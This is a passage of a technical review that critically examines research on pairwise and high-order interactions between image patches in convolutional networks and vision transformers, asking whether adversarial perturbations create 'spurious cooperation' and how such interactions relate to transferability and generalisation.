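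The published figures are too large to be plausible averages over all pairs. Scaled to the fall of 0.069 at 0.95n, the shares imply that the log-probability fell by about 120. The attack lowered the true class's score by only about 8 points. Rising scores for other classes would lower the log-probability further, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The figures may be this large because the sampled pairs were close neighbours, which tend to interact more strongly. Ren and colleagues describe 200 randomly chosen pairs and mention no limit on distance, but later studies with the same sampling numbers did impose one. Neighbours within two patches of each other make up 8% of all pairs. If only those pairs interacted, the implied fall would be about 10, close to the size of the attack. The figures are more useful for comparing orders than for measuring the total effect, and if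 this explanation is right, they describe cooperation over short distances.

A separate experiment varied the strength of the attack on the standard ResNet-18 by raising the number of PGD steps from 4 to 32. The fall in the interaction grew from 0.05 to 0.15 at order 0.7n and from 0.23 to 0.61 at order 0.95n. The fall at 0.95n was four to five times the fall at 0.7n at each strength, so stronger attacks increased the fall at both orders roughly in proportion. Even the weakest attack's fall of 0.23 was more than three times the fall of 0.069 in the main experiment. Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference, but these attacks were probably not held to an effect of 8 points.

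### Interactions for the wrong class

Ren and colleagues repeated the measurement with the log-probability of the wrong class as the reward, because measurements for the true class cannot show whether a perturbation creates cooperation. In an untargeted attack, the wrong class is the one the network ends up choosing. High-order interactions for that class rose significantly, though they report this result as a graph without numerical values.

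This is the closest either study comes to showing that the perturbation creates new cooperation, but the interaction for one class can also rise because cooperation for another is lost. Suppose that two patches in a clean photograph of a shark add 2 more points to the "shark" score together than they do separately, and that the "container ship" score never changes. As long as "shark" is far ahead of all other classes, the log-probability of "container ship" is roughly its own score minus the "shark" score, so the pair's interaction for "container ship" is about −2. If the perturbation destroys the cooperation for "shark", that interaction rises to about 0, even though the "container ship" score is still the same.

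Ren and colleagues also used a reward that excludes the true class's score. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other classes' pre-softmax scores. High-order interactions usually rose under this reward as well, which is better evidence that the perturbation strengthens combinations of patches that favour wrong classes.

It still does not rule out a loss, because classes share features inside the network. Suppose an internal feature for fins has a weight of +1 in the score for "shark" and −0.5 in the score for "container ship". If two patches together raise this feature by 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, their interaction is +2 for "shark" and −1 for "container ship". Destroying the feature raises the interaction for "container ship" from −1 to 0.

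Ren and colleagues report average increases but do not follow individual pairs from the clean image to its attacked copy. An experimenter could track each pair using the same masks and perturbations, and record both class scores before the softmax. These scores would show whether the true class loses support, the wrong class gains it, or both.

### Removing parts of the attack

The deletion test described earlier gave similar results for a standard DenseNet-161 and the two ResNets. With DenseNet-161, removing 10% of the pixels restored the correct label in 27.2% of the attacked images, and removing 30% restored it in 56.4%. Masking one large square restored it in 11.3%.

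Ren and colleagues attribute the recovery to the loss of high-order interactions, but their formula shows that deletion weakens interactions over a wide range of orders and that the effect grows gradually with order. After 10% of the pixels are deleted, an interaction of order 0 keeps 90% of its weight in the average score, one of order 0.5n keeps 80%, and one of order 0.8n keeps 50%. The weight reaches zero at about order 0.9n.

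Deletion also removes part of the perturbation and smooths out the rest. A control could separate the loss of context from the loss of the perturbation by restoring a random 10% of the pixels to their original values and leaving the rest attacked. The photograph would then be complete, but part of the perturbation would be missing. If this corrected about as many labels as deletion, removing part of the perturbation would be enough to explain the result. The experiment also needs a count of clean images that lose their correct label after the same deletion, since deletion can destroy useful evidence.

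A test based on singular value decomposition has the same difficulty. This method treats an image as a table of numbers and breaks it into simple patterns, each combining one profile across the columns with one down the rows. Keeping only the strongest patterns preserves the broad layout and discards much of the fine detail. When Ren and colleagues kept a quarter of the patterns, high-order interactions rose markedly in attacked images compared with clean ones. This is consistent with the recovery of lost cooperation, but the procedure probably removes much of the perturbation too. The result therefore shows that the negative interactions depend on the perturbation, but not what kind of cooperation was involved.

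### The result behind "spurious cooperation"

Sumiyasu and colleagues studied ResNet-18 and AlexNet, two convolutional networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. They generated the attacked images using I-FGSM with an epsilon of 16/255.

Sumiyasu and colleagues sample 50 images, 200 nearby pairs per image and 100 contexts per pair. This gives a million values of Δf at each order, but far fewer independent observations, because values from the same image share its content and perturbation. At the lowest and highest orders, each pair has only one possible context, so its 100 draws all give the same value. They plot the median and the middle half of the values but don't estimate how much the curves would vary with another 50 images.

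For ResNet-18, the interactions were strongly negative at orders of about 0.8n to 1.0n, where the context contained at least 205 patches. AlexNet showed the same tendency, and since the two convolutional networks are quite different, the result is unlikely to be peculiar to ResNet-18. It also agrees with the fall at high orders that Ren and colleagues found in their six networks, although they used a different reward and controlled the strength of their attack.

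At the highest order, a negative interaction means that masking two patches together raises the log-odds of the true class by less than the sum of the gains from masking each alone. Suppose these log-odds are −10 for a whole attacked image, −8 with either of two patches masked, and −7 with both masked. The interaction is −10 + 8 + 8 − 7 = −1. Masking either patch restores 2 points, but masking both restores only 3. One would expect this if the attack needs both patches and largely fails when either is missing. The result would be the same whether the two patches formed a harmful pattern in the picture or merely held two necessary parts of the perturbation.

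### Why the sign matters

Earlier studies often used interaction strength, which ignores the sign. If a pair's interaction changes from +0.5 to −0.5, its strength stays the same even though its effect on the true class has reversed. Sumiyasu and colleagues compared four networks, two of them convolutional, on clean images. The networks' strength curves looked much alike and were high at both ends, but their signed interaction curves differed.

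Another weakness of the usual measure of strength is that it divides the average strength at each order by the average over all orders, so a rise at one order may only reflect a fall at others. Suppose the strengths at a low, middle and high order are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Their average is 0.2, and the relative strength at the high order is 1.5. If an attack halves only the first two values, the average drops to 0.15 and the relative strength at the high order rises to 2, although the strength there is still 0.3.

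The abstract of the 2022 preprint reports stronger high-order interactions in attacked images and concludes that perturbations create spurious features. The results section reports strongly negative values for these interactions. The two descriptions are compatible, because a strongly negative value is large in absolute terms, but they support different conclusions. Greater strength alone might suggest that the network relies more on combinations of patches, while negative values mean that these combinations lower the log-odds of the true class.

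The sign of an interaction also needs careful interpretation. In one photograph of a shark, most pairs of patches with strongly positive interactions lie on the animal's body, and so do most pairs with strongly negative interactions at middle orders. Sumiyasu and colleagues attribute the negative interactions to features that the network learned from its training images but that do not generalise. Redundancy is at least as plausible an explanation, because two patches of the same shark can repeat the same evidence. Comparing similar maps of a clean image and its attacked copy would show whether the negative pairs at high orders appear in new places or where useful pairs used to be.

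### Does the conclusion follow?

Sumiyasu and colleagues say in their introduction that the attack diverts the network from useful cooperation at low orders to spurious cooperation at other orders, but they describe no loss at low orders when they discuss ResNet-18. Ren and colleagues found that these orders hardly changed, with order 0.1n accounting for only 0.3% of the total change. Useful cooperation may well disappear, but the measurements do not show that it disappears at low orders.

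In another experiment in the preprint, Sumiyasu and colleagues averaged the interactions over pairs and orders to get one value per image. The values for attacked images shifted strongly towards the negative. They interpret this shift as damage to, or loss of, cooperation that used to raise the score. Elsewhere they mention that the perturbation might also turn existing features into misleading ones. Yet they infer from the negative values at high orders that the attack creates spurious cooperation. Loss, reversal and creation can all produce a negative shift, and neither result shows which of them occurred.

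Their reward is the log-odds of the true class, so it also cannot identify what supports the wrong class. Ren and colleagues' measurements for wrong classes make it more credible that the perturbation creates such support, but they do not show which patterns provide it.

The part of the conclusion about global shapes and textures rests on earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which linked high orders to global patterns. The negative values do not reveal these shapes and textures, and whether the link holds for attacked images is a separate question.

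The strength of the attack makes it even harder to connect the measurements with the wrong label. An epsilon of 1/255 already fools ResNet-18 in 99.6% of cases, but the interaction measurements used 16/255 and did not control the effect on the score. An attack that continues after the label has changed can keep lowering the log-odds of the true class, so part of the measured change may not be needed for the error.

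Ren and colleagues' experiment on attack strength suggests that the concentration at high orders would remain in a weaker attack, but with smaller values. Their weakest attack still used four steps, though, and may have gone well beyond what was needed to change the label. Repeating the interaction measurements at 1/255, or stopping each attack just after the label changes, would be a better test. Negative interactions already present at that point would be a stronger candidate for the cause of the error, while any that appeared only as the attack continued would be a side effect of excessive strength.

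### Later work and replication

The 2022 study appears to exist only as a preprint, and no peer-reviewed version or independent replication of its results on attacked images is known. The earlier study by Ren and colleagues supports the fall at high orders, but it did not test the claim about spurious shapes and textures.

The same three researchers later published a peer-reviewed paper on a different problem, *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024), in which they developed a method for finding small groups of patches that are enough for a correct classification. They summarize the earlier preprint only as finding that "the distribution of interactions varies with the type of misclassified images", and mention neither spurious cooperation nor global shapes and textures.

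The later paper also interprets negative interactions differently. In one of its experiments, each image contains four handwritten digits and is labeled with their sum, counting repeated digits once. If two of the digits are 7s, their interaction is −7 because the second 7 adds nothing to the sum. Sumiyasu and colleagues describe this as an overlap of information, the same redundancy seen earlier in the two wheels, rather than as the harmful cooperation described in the 2022 preprint.

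Overlap is a less natural explanation for a large negative shift after an attack, because the perturbation does not duplicate anything in the photograph. But the perturbation can itself contain redundant parts, and the image may still hold redundant evidence for the true class that outweighs any remaining cooperation. The preprint does not rule out these cases. The 2024 paper also acknowledges the problem described earlier, that masking can introduce new features into a convolutional network's input.

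Some later evidence does link high-order interactions to vulnerability. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used special training losses to make networks rely more on interactions of chosen orders. Networks that favoured low orders were more robust to attack than those that favoured high orders. Unlike the earlier measurements, this experiment changed the interactions on purpose and then observed the effect on robustness. But the attack tests used tabular data instead of images, and the research group overlaps with that of Ren and colleagues, so the experiment is not an independent replication of the claim about attacked photographs.

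## Comparisons with other errors, vision transformers and transferred attacks

A change in high-order interactions would be much stronger evidence of how attacks work if it appeared only in attacked images. Sumiyasu and colleagues also measured interactions on photographs that a network misclassified without any attack, and on photographs degraded by fog or noise.

### Ordinary errors

ResNet-18's interactions looked much the same at every order on clean images it misclassified and on those it classified correctly. The average interaction per image also had a similar distribution in both groups. Sumiyasu and colleagues infer that features cooperate similarly whether or not the network's answer is right, and therefore that ordinary errors and attacks have different causes.

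The graphs cannot support such a firm conclusion, because a score can fall a long way without visibly changing them. As calculated earlier, lowering the average interaction by only about 0.0002 at every order lowers the score by 6 points, enough to reduce a probability of 0.9 to about 0.02. The effects of single patches, which the graphs leave out, could also produce an ordinary error.

The two kinds of error may also differ in severity, since an attack at 16/255 is much stronger than an error requires, while an ordinary error may leave the true class in second place. Attacked images could have more extreme interactions simply because their scores fell further. Stopping each attack when the log-odds reached the level of a typical ordinary error would make the comparison fairer.

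### Fog and noise

Sumiyasu and colleagues sampled 50 fogged photographs from ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. They used the heaviest fog, level 5, and examined the photographs that the network misclassified. In ResNet-18, low-order interactions were weaker on these photographs than on correctly classified clean images, and high-order interactions were moderately stronger. They conclude that fog destroys local cooperation and creates spurious global cooperation, nearly the same explanation they give for attacks.

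Fog reduces contrast, so filters respond less to whatever is in a patch, and this may be a simpler explanation for the weakening at low orders. If fog mixes each pixel half and half with white, an edge between values of 50 and 200 becomes an edge between 152.5 and 227.5, and the response of the vertical-edge filter described earlier drops from 450 to 225. Lower contrast does not obviously explain the rise at high orders.

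Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each colour value, had much the same effect as fog in every network except AlexNet. Yet adversarial training makes networks less robust to fog and more robust to Gaussian noise. If stronger high-order interactions reflected the weakness that adversarial training repairs, one would expect the two corruptions to have different effects.

A rise in high-order interaction strength therefore does not show that an image was attacked. The strongly negative values in attacked images might, since fog produced a milder change, but they might also reflect how far the score fell. The preprint does not match the corruptions to the attack in size or effect. It also does not follow the same photographs from clean to foggy, so those that failed in fog may have been harder to begin with.

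Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, compared attacks with noise of the same size. They removed parts of the perturbation while leaving the photograph intact, and found that attacks with many steps usually produce larger interactions between these parts than noise does. The parts of an attack therefore seem to work together differently from the parts of noise, but this does not show which patterns in the image the network responds to.

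High-order interactions also occur in difficult images that have not been attacked or corrupted. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) extracted AND and OR interactions from two convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on handwritten digits. The images with the highest loss during training tended to have many high-order interactions, whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled, whereas easy images had mostly low-order ones.

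That finding seems to conflict with the results for ResNet-18's errors on clean images, where the interactions look ordinary. But effects that cancel each other out can leave the median near zero, although they should widen the spread. The two studies also define order differently, and a high loss during training is not the same as an error on a new image.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether interactions generalise by comparing their average effects on training and test images. They calculated the overlap by adding up the smaller of each interaction's two averages and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If three interactions have averages of 2, 1 and 0 on training images and 2, 0 and 1 on test images, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap was lower for higher-order interactions in three convolutional networks and a language model.

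*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) proposes a different account, in which interactions that fail to generalise are most common at middle orders. The order of an AND interaction is the number of patches it needs, so its account may still be compatible with the high-order changes in attacked images. As calculated earlier, an effect that needs 10 of 256 patches is almost absent from pairwise interactions of order 127 but 70% present at order 243. A useless pattern of modest size could therefore appear at high orders in the graphs that Sumiyasu and colleagues use, with or without an attack.

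### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each list with a weighted mix of information from other patches. The network computes these weights separately for each image, whereas a trained convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image and covers only a small neighbourhood. Sumiyasu and colleagues tested two transformers, DeiT-Ti and Swin-T. In DeiT-Ti, every patch can receive information from every other patch from the first layer onward. Swin-T restricts attention to small windows whose positions shift between layers.

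On attacked images, Swin-T's median interaction moved only slightly below zero. The values spread widely, and at middle to high orders the middle 50% of them extended about equally far above and below zero. DeiT-Ti showed almost the same pattern. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that the milder shift may explain why Swin-T is more robust than ResNet-18. The table gives the share of 1,000 correctly classified images on which their attack succeeded.

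| Epsilon | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| 0.5/255 | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| 1/255 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

Fooling Swin-T as often as ResNet-18 requires about twice the epsilon: the attack succeeds on 93.7% of images at 1/255 with Swin-T and on 92.4% at 0.5/255 with ResNet-18. But the interactions were measured at 16/255, where the attack fools both networks every time. A difference in attack success therefore doesn't explain the difference in interactions, and an attack can succeed without a strongly negative median interaction at high orders.

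Equally successful attacks may have lowered ResNet-18's log-odds for the true class much more than Swin-T's. Matching the attacks by their effect on this score, as Ren and colleagues did, would make the comparison with transformers more convincing.

Transformers also have high-order interactions that an attack can disturb. Deng and colleagues (2025) measured interaction strength on clean images in five vision transformers, including versions of Swin and DeiT. All five had strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones in between, as convolutional networks do. Swin-T differs under attack because its strong positive and strong negative interactions are about equally common, so its median stays near zero.

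Swin-T also differed from ResNet-18 on ordinary errors. At order 0, its interactions were mostly positive on correctly classified images and tended to be negative on misclassified ones. DeiT-Ti showed no such clear difference, so the pattern does not seem to hold for transformers in general. The pattern also comes from almost fully masked images, where interactions are hardest to interpret.

### Different responses to masking

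The difference between the two architectures under attack could arise because they respond differently to masking. Sumiyasu and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that an experimenter can hide patches from a transformer by blocking attention to them instead of painting them over. They knew of only one earlier study that had calculated Shapley values this way, and it was not their own, so their 2022 results for transformers almost certainly come from painted-over patches.

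Painting over squares of the image is an awkward way to remove information from DeiT-Ti, because the network's patches are 16 pixels wide and the masked squares are 14. A masked square never covers a whole patch, and most squares overlap two or four patches. DeiT-Ti therefore receives many patches that are part photograph and part mask.

On clean images, however, ResNet-18 and Swin-T had similar median interactions at all orders. The medians would probably have differed more if masking alone disrupted the two networks in very different ways. The networks more likely differ in how well a perturbation remains effective when parts of it are removed.

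ResNet-18 and Swin-T could lose the same number of points, but if ResNet-18's score collapses only as the last patches appear and Swin-T's falls evenly from the first patch, only ResNet-18 will have strongly negative high-order interactions. This would be a real difference in how fragile the perturbation is, but the attack need not have created global features in either network.

The test proposed earlier, which masks the photograph but leaves the whole perturbation in place, would check this explanation too. For DeiT-Ti, one could also mask squares that match the network's patches and block attention to them. If the contrast with ResNet-18 disappeared in these tests, masking would be the likely cause.

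### Transferred attacks

An attack transfers when a perturbation computed on one network, the source, also fools another, the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds the condition that the attacker does not adapt the perturbation to the target. Transfer helps test the claim of spurious cooperation because it can show whether the cooperation affects more than one network.

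Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, and tested each family's perturbations on the other family. They varied the attack settings but kept the perturbation's L2 length constant. Settings that produced larger interactions also produced perturbations that transferred less well.

Sumiyasu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for ResNet-18, although the two studies measured different things. At each order, they split the attacked images in half by average interaction. For high orders, the half with the higher average transferred better, but it transferred less well when Swin-T was the source.

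| | Wang and colleagues | Sumiyasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Parts of the perturbation | Patches of the attacked image |
| Removing a player | Restores the original pixels | Masks the patch |
| Reward | Highest wrong-class score minus true-class score | Log-odds of the true class |
| Positive interaction | Parts help the attack together | Patches support the true class together |
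| Orders | Averaged | Separate |
| Comparison | Between attack settings | Between images under one attack |
| Source networks | ResNets and DenseNets | ResNet-18 and Swin-T |

The rewards have opposite signs, which removes much of the conflict. Suppose two parts of a perturbation each lower the log-odds of the true class by 1 when present alone, and together lower it by 5. With only two classes, Wang and colleagues would record an interaction of 5 − 1 − 1 = +3. Sumiyasu and colleagues would record −3 if the patches of the original photograph do not interact.

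In ResNet-18, high-order interactions on attacked images are strongly negative, so the "higher" half is largely images where they are less negative. Both studies therefore suggest that a perturbation transfers better when its parts depend less on one another. This fits poorly with the claim about global shapes and textures. If the negative interactions came from patterns that many networks recognise, the attacked images with the most negative values should transfer best, but they transfer worst when ResNet-18 is the source network.

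The formula that Wang and colleagues use helps explain why. For each part of the perturbation, they subtract its effect on an otherwise clean image from its effect when all the other parts are present. They average these differences over the n parts and divide by n − 1. The result equals the average interaction over all pairs and orders because the changes in a part's contribution from one order to the next add up to the difference between its last and first values. With 256 parts, the calculation requires only 514 runs of the network.

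They then modified the attack to keep this average low. With DenseNet-201 as the source and Inception-v4, another convolutional network, as the target, the success rate rose from 37.6% to 63.0%. With ResNet-34 as the source and DenseNet-201 as the target, it rose from 65.4% to 86.0%. The rate did not rise in some cases where transfer was already nearly complete. For example, perturbations computed on three networks at once fooled DenseNet-201 in 96.8% of cases before the change and 94.0% after it.

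This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes the interactions directly. But the formula also shows that the average interaction falls when each part of the perturbation is effective on its own and the rest works without it. Such a perturbation should be less affected by differences between networks, whatever patterns it contains. When Wang and colleagues used only the interaction term, without the instruction to cause an error, the perturbations still transferred moderately well, so lowering interactions may also cause errors by itself.

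Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, explain how repeated steps create these interactions. They approximate the interaction between parts a and b as

I(a,b) ≈ δ(a) × H(a,b) × δ(b)

where δ is the size of the change in each part and H(a,b) is how quickly the loss's slope for one part changes as the other part changes. H therefore describes the curvature of the loss, and repeated steps favour directions in which the slope keeps growing. In a direction with curvature λ, an attack of total step size β multiplies the original slope by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ, while a single step multiplies it by β. For β = 1 and λ = 2, the factors are about 3.2 and 1.

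The curvature is specific to the source network, so an attack that exploits it may work less well on other networks. The closest wrong class may also differ between networks. An attack that pushes the source towards "dog" on a photograph of a cat may have little effect on a target whose closest wrong class is "horse". The derivation leaves out the sign and clipping steps of I-FGSM, so it describes a tendency rather than exact values for that attack.

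Zhang and colleagues also state in their 2022 paper that high-order interactions between parts of a perturbation transfer less than low-order ones. After the change of sign, this agrees with the ResNet-18 result. Swin-T remains the exception, and neither study of perturbation parts tested transformers as sources or targets.

The exception is based on only 50 images. Each half contains 25, so one image changes a half's success rate on one target by 4 percentage points. If half of the attacks transferred, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 points between the halves. The trend across orders is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every order uses the same images.

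The choice of targets may also explain the reversal. Sumiyasu and colleagues used ResNet-18, Swin-T, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, of which only Swin-T is a transformer. Attacks from ResNet-18 were therefore tested mostly on other convolutional networks, while attacks from Swin-T were tested only on a different family. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) reports that developing an attack on convolutional or transformer networks shifts its success towards targets of the same family. Testing Swin-T's perturbations on DeiT-Ti and other transformers would show whether the reversal comes from the source network or from crossing between families. No later study is known to have repeated the comparison between ResNet-18 and Swin-T.

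A more direct test would compare the interactions in the source and the target. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) defines a measure of the share of one network's interactions at each order that a separately trained network also has, with positive and negative interactions treated separately. An experimenter could apply this measure to attacked images that fool both networks. If the source's negative high-order interactions rarely appeared in the target, they could not be causing the target's error.

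## Training experiments on what high-order interactions represent

The phrase "global shapes and textures" goes back to a study of clean images, *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2021). They trained networks on specially built datasets and measured which orders of interaction became stronger or weaker. They propose that low-order interactions represent local colours, edges and textures, middle-order interactions represent larger and more complicated patterns, and high-order interactions represent specific large-scale patterns. They divided each image into a 32-by-32 grid, so n was 1,024 instead of 256.

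### Texture categories and noisy training

KTH-TIPS-2b is a collection of texture photographs in 11 categories. Cheng and colleagues merged images from each pair of categories to make 55 new categories, for a total of 66, then from each group of three to make another 165, for a total of 231. They trained ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on each of the three datasets. The more categories a network had to separate, the weaker its middle-order interactions were. Their explanation is that a network that must distinguish very similar textures drops ambiguous combinations of patches and keeps only the few that reveal a subtle difference.

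Merging images makes the textures harder to tell apart, but it also requires the network to recognise which textures occur together. In the largest dataset, 220 of the 231 categories are combinations of two or three textures. The interaction strengths are also relative, so middle orders may appear weaker only because low or high orders are stronger.

In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues studied shape with the 30 largest categories of Caltech 101, a set of object photographs, and texture with the 66 texture categories. They trained three ResNets on each dataset, with and without random noise in the training images. Noise changed the relative strengths of the interaction orders more in the texture networks. They conclude that networks encode textures more flexibly than shapes. A network can represent marble as many small repeated patterns or as a few larger ones, but it represents a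 bicycle mainly through medium-sized parts such as the frame.

A simpler explanation is that noise in individual pixels hides fine surface patterns more than outlines, so the texture networks had more to relearn. The object photographs also contain texture, and nothing forced the networks trained on them to use shape. Cheng and colleagues draw conclusions about low and middle orders from these two experiments, but the claim about attacks concerns orders above 0.8n.

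### Whole bird heads and memorised images

To study high-order interactions, Cheng and colleagues pasted bird heads onto photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on two tasks, several times each from different starting weights. In the first task, the network had to distinguish images with a whole head from images with part of one, which requires checking that the head is complete. In the second, it had to distinguish images with a head from images without, and a beak or an eye is enough to do that. The networks trained on the first task had stronger high-order interactions than those trained on the second, and the results varied little between runs.

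This is their best evidence for a link between high orders and large shapes, because the task forced the networks to use a larger pattern. But the networks also needed the pattern to be complete, and as shown earlier, even a small pattern can produce mainly high-order interactions if the network needs all of it. For a pair of patches in a head that covers 40 of the image's 256 patches, a random context of 243 patches has about a 16% chance of including the other 38, and a context of 127 almost never includes them. A network that had to distinguish a complete square of fur from one with a missing corner would presumably show the same rise in high-order interactions, even though it would be using texture instead of shape.

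Another experiment used images that a network could only memorise. Cheng and colleagues added faint noise to randomly chosen training images and gave them random labels. They altered 50 to 300 images in Tiny ImageNet and 30 to 90 in Caltech 101, then trained ResNet-18 on each altered dataset. At orders above 0.8n, the memorised images had higher average interactions than ordinary images. A larger share of their interaction strength was also positive. For example, this share is 4/5 for interactions of +3, +1 and −1.

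High-order interactions therefore helped the network produce labels unrelated to the images. An image with a random label need not share any shape or texture with the rest of its class, so these interactions probably depended on details specific to that image. Interactions of order above 0.8n supported the memorised label, whereas in attacked images they have the opposite sign and lower the score of the true class. An attack might conceivably work by triggering memorised patterns for a wrong class, but this experiment did not test that.

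### The sea behind the merganser

Cheng and colleagues interpret high-order interactions as the network's memory of specific large-scale patterns. Their main example of a global texture is the sea behind a red-breasted merganser, a diving duck. They say the network classifies such a photograph by combining the bird with the water, and that hiding either makes the classification worse.

The researchers chose examples like this by sorting ImageNet photographs. They first measured interaction strength at order 0.9n and divided it by the difference between the network's scores for the whole image and the fully masked one. They then used two other networks, one biased towards shape and one towards texture, to decide which kind of information each photograph mainly contained. The table shows the examples they picked.

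| | Strong high-order interactions | Weak high-order interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly shape | Hourglass, iron | Mountain bike, rocking chair |
| Mainly texture | Red-breasted merganser, black grouse | Rape blossom, stone wall |

Shape and texture appear in both columns, so the order of an interaction does not distinguish them. Only results from the other two networks do, and Sumiyasu and colleagues made no such comparison on attacked images. Either kind of pattern would fit their phrase "global shapes and textures", which makes it hard to refute.

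The merganser is also an odd example of texture, because the important feature of the photograph is the combination of a particular bird and a particular background. Many researchers would call the sea a spurious cue, but it raises the score of the true class on clean images, so its cooperation with the bird is meaningful in the sense used for attacks.

Dividing by the score difference makes the sorting less reliable. An interaction strength of 0.1 becomes 0.01 if the whole image scores 10 points above the masked one, but 0.05 if the difference is only 2 points. Some photographs may therefore count as "global" because they are hard to classify. The measure would be even less stable on attacked images, whose scores can fall close to that of the masked image.

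What an order represents also depends on the network. Cheng and colleagues measured how consistently a pair of patches raises or lowers the score in different contexts. They divided the absolute value of the summed interactions by the sum of their absolute values, so interactions of +2, +1 and −1 give 2/4 = 0.5. In ResNets with 3×3 filters, low-order interactions were more consistent than middle-order ones. With filters 7 or 11 pixels wide, the higher orders were more consistent. A wide filter covers a large pattern in one step, so an order of 0.9n may not represent the same kind of pattern in every architecture.

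Cheng and colleagues also give a second interpretation of high orders, unrelated to scale. A high-order interaction measures what happens when a few patches are missing from an otherwise complete image, so one can see it as a simple effect of their absence. This interpretation fits attacks at least as well as the one based on scale, because removing a few patches may be enough to disable a perturbation.

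None of these experiments measured interactions in attacked images. Cheng and colleagues address attacks only by citing the earlier finding by Ren and colleagues that perturbations mainly affect high-order interactions. The third part of the claim about spurious cooperation therefore depends on the untested assumption that high-order interactions represent the same kinds of pattern in an attacked image as in a clean one.

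### Patterns that fail to generalise

The experiment with random labels suggests instead that high-order interactions are mostly patterns that help on the training images but fail on new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the interactions on training and test images overlap less at higher orders. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* reports the same decline for other convolutional networks, including AlexNet.

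The decline may partly be a statistical artefact. Suppose sampling error raises an interaction's average by 0.01 on the training images and lowers it by 0.01 on the test images. If the true average is 0.10, the overlap is 0.09/0.11, or 82%. If the true average is 0.01, the overlap is 0/0.02, or zero. High-order interactions that change sign from image to image have averages near zero, so they would show little overlap even between two random halves of the training set. The overlap between such halves would provide a baseline. The formula also averages the effect of same-numbered patches over different photographs, although a patch may contain a wing in one and sky in another.

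In the same 2025 paper, the order of an AND or OR interaction is the number of patches it involves. The paper claims that interactions that generalise have a "decay-shaped" distribution, strongest at the lowest orders and fading as the order rises, while those that fail to generalise have a "spindle-shaped" distribution, weak at the lowest and highest orders and strongest in the middle.

The spindle is what one would expect from random effects. The calculation uses ten patches per image and adds up the strength of all interactions of each order. Ten patches form 10 sets of one patch, 252 sets of five, 10 sets of nine and one set of ten. If every set had a random effect of about the same strength, the total would peak at order 5 because there are more sets of five than of any other size. The paper models the spindle with this count, adjusted because not all patches interact in a trained network.

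Noise during training can explain the decay. Under the theory's assumptions, noise makes the activation of an interaction uncertain, and the variance doubles with each patch added to the set, so a set of ten patches has 256 times the variance of a pair. Training under this uncertainty weakens interactions among large sets most, much as penalized regression shrinks the coefficients with the largest penalties.

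Both shapes appeared in measurements during training. Before the gap between training and test loss began to widen, AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16 mainly lost the spindle-shaped interactions created by their random starting weights and kept decay-shaped ones. When the gap widened, new interactions again formed a spindle. Adding noise to the weights of a trained network also produced a spindle.

In a similar experiment, the researchers perturbed images with the fast gradient sign method and recorded how the interactions differed from those on the clean images. The differences formed a spindle. In one test, increasing the perturbation from 2/256 to 16/256 made the spindle larger but hardly affected the decay-shaped part. If this holds for real attacks, perturbations mostly add interactions and leave much of the meaningful cooperation in place.

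Several points call for caution. The paper's formula for the perturbation adds the sign of the gradient of the true class's log-odds, which should raise that class's score, whereas an attack would subtract the sign. The formula may be a misprint, but the paper does not report whether the images were misclassified. The paper also assumes that the perturbation contains nothing that generalises. The split into two parts comes from fitting two curves with fixed shapes to the total interaction strength at each order, so it does not track individual interactions from the clean image to the perturbed one.

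The two measures define order differently, so a spindle can still be consistent with the high-order effects in attacked images. The signs are harder to reconcile, because the model of the spindle gives positive and negative effects the same total strength. They should largely cancel and leave a median near zero, which resembles the result for Swin-T, but ResNet-18's interactions were strongly negative. Random, useless patterns alone would not produce such a one-sided shift. Either the attack or the masking, by disabling the perturbation, must have pushed the interactions in that direction.

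### Images that confuse one network but not another

If high-order interactions represented large shapes and textures in the photographs, one might expect different networks to have them on the same images. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this on CIFAR-10. For each image, they calculated the average order of its interactions, weighted by strength. An image with an interaction strength of 3 at order 2 and 1 at order 6 has an average order of (3 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 3. They call images with a high average "confusing samples", because the networks classify them with patterns that seldom generalise.

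Two networks of the same design with different starting weights usually had different confusing samples, despite similar accuracy. This difference came mostly from the early layers. When Zhang and colleagues gave two networks the same first layer, taken from another trained network, the two networks' confusing samples became similar, even though each network learned from its own set of 1,000 images. Changing the later layers or the architecture had less effect.

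An image's content, such as the sea behind a merganser, is the same whichever network processes it. If strong high-order interactions depend so much on a network's early weights, that content cannot fully explain them. This argument is not decisive, because Cheng and colleagues propose that a network uses global patterns only when local ones are not enough, and which local patterns it has learned may also depend on its starting weights. Zhang and colleagues also present the comparison as scatter plots without giving a correlation.

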